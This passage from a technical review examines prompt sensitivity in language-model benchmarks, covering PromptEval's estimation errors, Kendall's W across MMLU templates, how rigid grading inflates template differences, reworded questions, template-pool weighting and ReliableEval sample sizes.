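| 10% | −5.20 | −4.69 | −4.59 | −4.76 |
| 20% | +1.49 | +1.70 | +1.93 | +1.71 |
| 40% | +1.56 | +1.91 | +1.86 | +1.95 |
| 60% | +1.62 | +1.60 | +1.48 | +1.52 |
| 80% | +1.55 | +1.53 | +1.68 | +1.49 |
| 100% | +1.37 | +1.52 | +1.49 | +1.33 |
| SIREN | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

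The reference value probably accounts for most of the size of the positive differences, though they look like the winner's curse. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks a candidate at random, slightly favoring stronger ones. A candidate that scores 0.35 is only about 10% more likely to be picked than one that scores 0.25. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the best candidate should exceed it.

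Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimates with its own target on fresh data, using mathematics and law questions with two search tools. The winner's reported score was off by an average of 0.22 points, and SIREN's estimate was off by 0.24. With so few candidates and more than a thousand questions, the winner's curse was small.

The negative differences are more worrying for PromptEval, because an estimate for the best candidate should not fall eight points below the approximate average of the shortlist. A likely cause is that many questions had no answers. With 5% of the cells, PromptEval had about 375 answers for 1,251 questions, so it had no information about the difficulty of at least 876 of them.

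If the software treats those questions as having average difficulty, its predictions will be too far from 50%. For example, suppose a template has ability −1, and half the questions have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. Its expected accuracy is the average of $\sigma(1)=0.73$ and $\sigma(-3)=0.05$, which is 0.39. Treating every question as having difficulty 0 gives $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. All 11 models scored below 50% on this test, so an error of this kind would lower their estimates.

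The table fits this explanation. Sampling 20% of the cells gives about 1,500 answers, enough for balanced sampling to reach every question, and the underestimate disappears. Random search, the other tool, kept ten candidates, so 10% of the cells was enough to reach every question. With the largest search budget, the underestimate was gone by 10%.

The same effect may contribute to PromptEval's larger errors on MMLU subjects with many questions, since 200 evaluations of a 1,000-question subject leave at least 800 questions untested. If so, a sensible minimum is one evaluation per question.

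### Borrowing information from other models and subjects

PromptEval estimates the distribution for each language model and subject separately. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (*N²-Bench*, 2025) used Polo and colleagues' MMLU data to test whether results for other models and subjects could help estimate a distribution. They arranged the data in a grid of 15 models by 57 subjects, with each entry a distribution over the 100 templates. They hid 30%, 50% or 70% of the entries and tried to reconstruct them.

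The nearest-neighbor methods estimate a model's missing distribution on a subject by combining other models' distributions on that subject. They use the models whose distributions are most similar to its own on the subjects where both have results. The methods can also use similar subjects instead of similar models.

Chin and colleagues measured error as the largest gap between the true and reconstructed $F$ (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). The error fell as they revealed more entries, and they concluded that the methods could recover the distributions with 30% of the entries missing.

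This saves far fewer evaluations than PromptEval does. With 30% of the entries missing, an evaluator still has to run all 100 templates on every question for the other 70%, while PromptEval's smallest budget used about 1% of the cells in each table. The two approaches could be combined by running a few evaluations in every entry and using a model that also learns from similar language models and subjects. Chin and colleagues tested only entries that were either complete or missing, so their results don't show how well this would work.

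## Is prompt sensitivity real, and which templates should count?

To test PromptEval, Polo and colleagues collected full results on MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The choice of template had fairly little effect on scores averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, however, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged about 10 points for most models.

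Chance could explain part of the larger gap within subjects. Suppose the template makes no difference to a model's answers on 90% of questions, and on the other 10% each template has a random 50% chance of getting the right answer. Even though no template is better than any other, the best of 100 would typically beat the worst by about 5 points in an MMLU subject of average size. Over the whole benchmark, the gap would be under 1 point because luck mostly cancels out over more questions.

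A template that is really better should do well in many subjects. Polo and colleagues checked this with Kendall's $W$, which Mizrahi and colleagues had used to measure how well templates agree in ranking models. Here each subject ranks the templates for one model. For $m$ rankings of $n$ templates,

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

To get $S$, add up each template's ranks, subtract the average total, then square the differences and sum them. In this invented example, three subjects rank three templates:

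| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Subject 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Subject 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The average total is 6, so $S=4+0+4=8$ and $W=96/216\approx0.44$.

In the real data, $W$ was 0.45 for Gemma-7B-it, 0.35 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and between 0.06 and 0.29 for the other 13 models. If the rankings from the 57 subjects were unrelated, $W$ would average about 0.02, so even the models with low $W$ had some templates that tended to do better across subjects. For the two models with the highest $W$, the top template contained many commas. Polo and colleagues suggest the commas may help a model separate the parts of the prompt.

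These values measure agreement between subjects within one model. To see whether the same templates work best for different models, Polo and colleagues compared the 15 models' template rankings within each subject. The highest $W$ for any subject was about 0.25, while unrelated rankings would average about 0.07. They found no template that was best for all models, which agrees with Sclar and colleagues' earlier results.

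### How the MMLU templates differ

All the MMLU templates come from one procedure, which changes a template's separator, spacing or operator (such as a colon) one at a time, then changes each new version in the same way. The templates therefore vary in formatting but not in how the instructions are worded. In the three models that Polo and colleagues examined, templates that differed in more features did not have significantly larger accuracy gaps.

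Besides the full results, they released a smaller file on Hugging Face with 85,500 rows, which matches one row for each combination of model, subject and template. Other researchers can use these files to test new estimation methods without rerunning the models.

### Does rigid grading create the differences?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from grading methods that mark correct answers as wrong. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each.

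For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared two ways of grading. Log-likelihood scoring takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In the other method, the model writes a reply, and a judge model reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, then decides whether the two answers match.

The choice of method can matter a lot when templates ask for different kinds of reply. One of the 12 templates asks the model to write "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that does this starts its reply with "I", so the probability it gives to starting with a bare "B" may be a poor guide to its answer.

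On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. Guessing among four options would get about 25%. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 when the judge did the scoring. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates give the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

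The standard deviation also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, from 14 points to 2. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the automatic grader could already recognize equivalent expressions, and rankings were about equally stable with either method.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured the effect of grading by regrading the same replies. Their default grader read only the first character of a reply. One of the five templates asked for reasoning before the answer, so replies often began with words such as "Let" or "First", and the grader marked them wrong. Five small open models averaged 14% accuracy on ARC-Challenge under this template and 80% under the other four. Searching the same replies for a stated final answer raised the 14% to 76%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and having the model supply one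 letter raised it to 81%.

Polo and colleagues' MMLU results could have the same weakness. They graded answers with LM-Eval-Harness, a standard testing program that can score log-likelihoods or match generated text. The PromptEval paper does not specify which method they used and mentions no judge model for MMLU. Their templates differed only in formatting, so they probably caused fewer mismatches than templates that ask for different kinds of reply, but formatting can also affect how a model begins its answer. The comma-heavy templates may have helped Gemma-7B-it choose more correct answers, or they may only have led it to answer in a form the grader accepted.

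PromptEval estimates the distribution of the grades it receives, so it cannot correct a poor grader. If better grading removed most of the differences between templates, PromptEval would also be less useful, because one average score would describe performance on all of them.

### What remains after better grading

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students grade one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions received the same verdict under every template, but only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have little effect, but on about a quarter of all the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

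Average accuracy can stay stable even when answers to individual questions change from template to template. If 100 questions out of 1,000 are coin tosses, the standard deviation across templates is only 5 questions, or 0.005, the same as Gemma-2's with the judge. Someone who needs a reliable answer to a particular question may still care about the prompt's wording.

Small differences can also reorder models of similar ability. With the judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 82.6% on ARC-Challenge and Ministral-8B averaged 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point. On GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Including the three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because models with very different scores rarely swap ranks.

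Other researchers still found substantial sensitivity. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Scores varied across templates on all three benchmarks, and the models' ranges often overlapped, so an evaluator could choose a template to support a particular ranking. Grading may account for some of this variation on the multiple-choice benchmarks, but it is a less likely explanation on SimpleQA, which has no official rule-based grader.

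Karmakar and Chatterjee also found differences after excluding the template that asked for reasoning. Among ten small models, the median gap between the best and worst of the other four templates was about 10 points on ARC-Challenge. The gap was 5 points for Phi-4-mini and 57 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering. But they graded these answers by the first character, which could penalize a model that starts with its reasoning. One of the four templates also included three solved examples, so it gave the models extra information as well as a different format.

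The evidence that grading alone doesn't explain prompt sensitivity is therefore weaker than the large gaps make it look. A better test would run the same varied templates on current models and grade every reply with both a rigid method and a reliable judge. The judge would need checking too, because on ARC-Challenge the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores was 2 points when it judged its own answers but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

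### Changing the question is a different test

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, but they reworded the benchmark questions and answer options instead of the template. In PromptEval's table, where each row is a template and each column is a question, this changes the columns.

| Study | What changed | Was the question reworded? |
|---|---|---|
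| Polo and colleagues (MMLU) | Separators, spacing and operators | No |
| Hua and colleagues | Instructions, option labels and requested form of reply | No |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Wording, order, framing, solved examples and requests for reasoning | No |
| Lior and colleagues | A broad range of wording and formatting | No |
| Kostić and colleagues | Words or sentence structure in the benchmark itself | Yes |

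Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's $\tau$, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 after the synonym changes. It was 0.93 on a reading-comprehension benchmark and 0.89 on a medical one.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from rewording that damaged the questions. In one published example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a model that has learned the theory could still miss the reworded answer. Kostić and colleagues instructed the language model that rewrote the questions to keep technical terms, but it did not always do so. Even without such errors, the result would measure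 how models respond to reworded questions, which PromptEval's distribution does not cover.

### Choosing the pool of templates

PromptEval takes the pool of templates as given and counts each one equally. Polo and colleagues call the choice of templates the key remaining challenge. They note that each choice matters less when there are many templates, but this holds better for the median than for the extreme quantiles.

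Suppose a pool has 100 ordinary templates with a median score of 0.70. The five lowest scores are 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.66, so the 5% quantile is 0.66. An evaluator now adds six odd formats, such as one with a comma after every word, and the model scores 0.40 with each:

| | Original pool | With six odd formats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of templates | 100 | 106 |
| Median | 0.70 | About 0.70 |
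| 5% quantile | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The 5% quantile is now the sixth-lowest score, which belongs to one of the odd formats. It has fallen by 26 points although the model is the same. If only one user in a thousand writes in these formats, 0.40 is a poor description of what unskilled users experience. Adding many slight variations of a good template would instead raise the 5% quantile.

An evaluator with records of real prompts could give each template a weight $w_i$ for how often users write that way, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted distribution would be

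$$F_w(x)=\sum_{i:\,S_i\le x}w_i$$

PromptEval estimates a score for every template, so applying the weights would take no further evaluations. But errors in the estimates for a few common templates would affect the result more than they would in an equally weighted pool. Records of real prompts would also show what the pool lacks. A novice may leave out necessary context or ask an ambiguous question, and changing separators can't reproduce that.

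### How many templates are enough?

Lior and colleagues start from a much larger space of possible prompts and estimate how many of them an evaluator needs to sample. They build the space partly from DOVE, a collection of 250 million model answers described in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Predictions Dataset* (2025). DOVE covers thousands of prompt variations per question and includes the models' full replies, so researchers could also use it to compare grading methods.

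Their method first runs a reference model on a large sample of prompt variations (100 in their experiments). It then draws many smaller subsets of each size $n$ and compares the average and variance of their scores with those for all 100. The required number is the smallest $n$ for which 95% of the subsets come within a chosen margin, such as one point. The evaluator then tests every model on that many randomly chosen variations.

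If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across variations, this rule requires about 26 variations to estimate the average. For a very large space of variations, the usual formula gives $(1.96\times3/1)^2\approx35$. The rule gives a lower number because it compares each subset with a sample of 100 that already contains it. A larger reference sample would reduce this bias but require more evaluations.

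The required number differed between models and benchmarks. Results for Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a smaller model may sometimes serve as the reference.

Lior and colleagues criticize PromptEval for assuming that answers are graded right or wrong, which makes it less suitable for generated text. PromptEval can convert partial credit to 0 or 1, but this loses information. They also say it depends on selecting representative questions, but that description fits tinyBenchmarks better, since PromptEval spreads its evaluations evenly over all questions.

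ReliableEval still requires someone to choose a pool by defining the space of prompts. Lior and colleagues treat all variations in that space as equally likely, though their framework allows other weights. The two methods could be combined, using ReliableEval to decide how many templates to sample and PromptEval to estimate their scores. Estimating the 5% quantile would probably require a larger sample than ReliableEval's rule gives, since the rule covers only the average and variance.

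### Variation between questions

Testing more templates cannot make up for testing too few questions. Suppose one model beats another by about three questions out of 100 under nearly every template. A different set of 100 questions could still easily reverse that lead.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, used Polo and colleagues' MMLU data to calculate the range of ranks each model could plausibly have. Their method can use either a score for each template, averaged over questions, to show how performance varies with the prompt, or a score for each question, averaged over templates, to show how it varies with the question.

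For their main analysis, Neuhof and Benjamini averaged over the 100 templates and compared the models question by question. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, they could not distinguish any of the 15 models from the others, even with 100 templates. PromptEval treats the benchmark's questions as fixed, so its distribution would not reveal this problem.

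Using the template scores instead requires more caution. The statistical tests treat the scores as a random sample, but Polo and colleagues generated their templates by repeatedly changing a few formatting features. A narrow range of ranks would show that the order is stable across similar formats, but the order could still change when users phrase requests in their own words.
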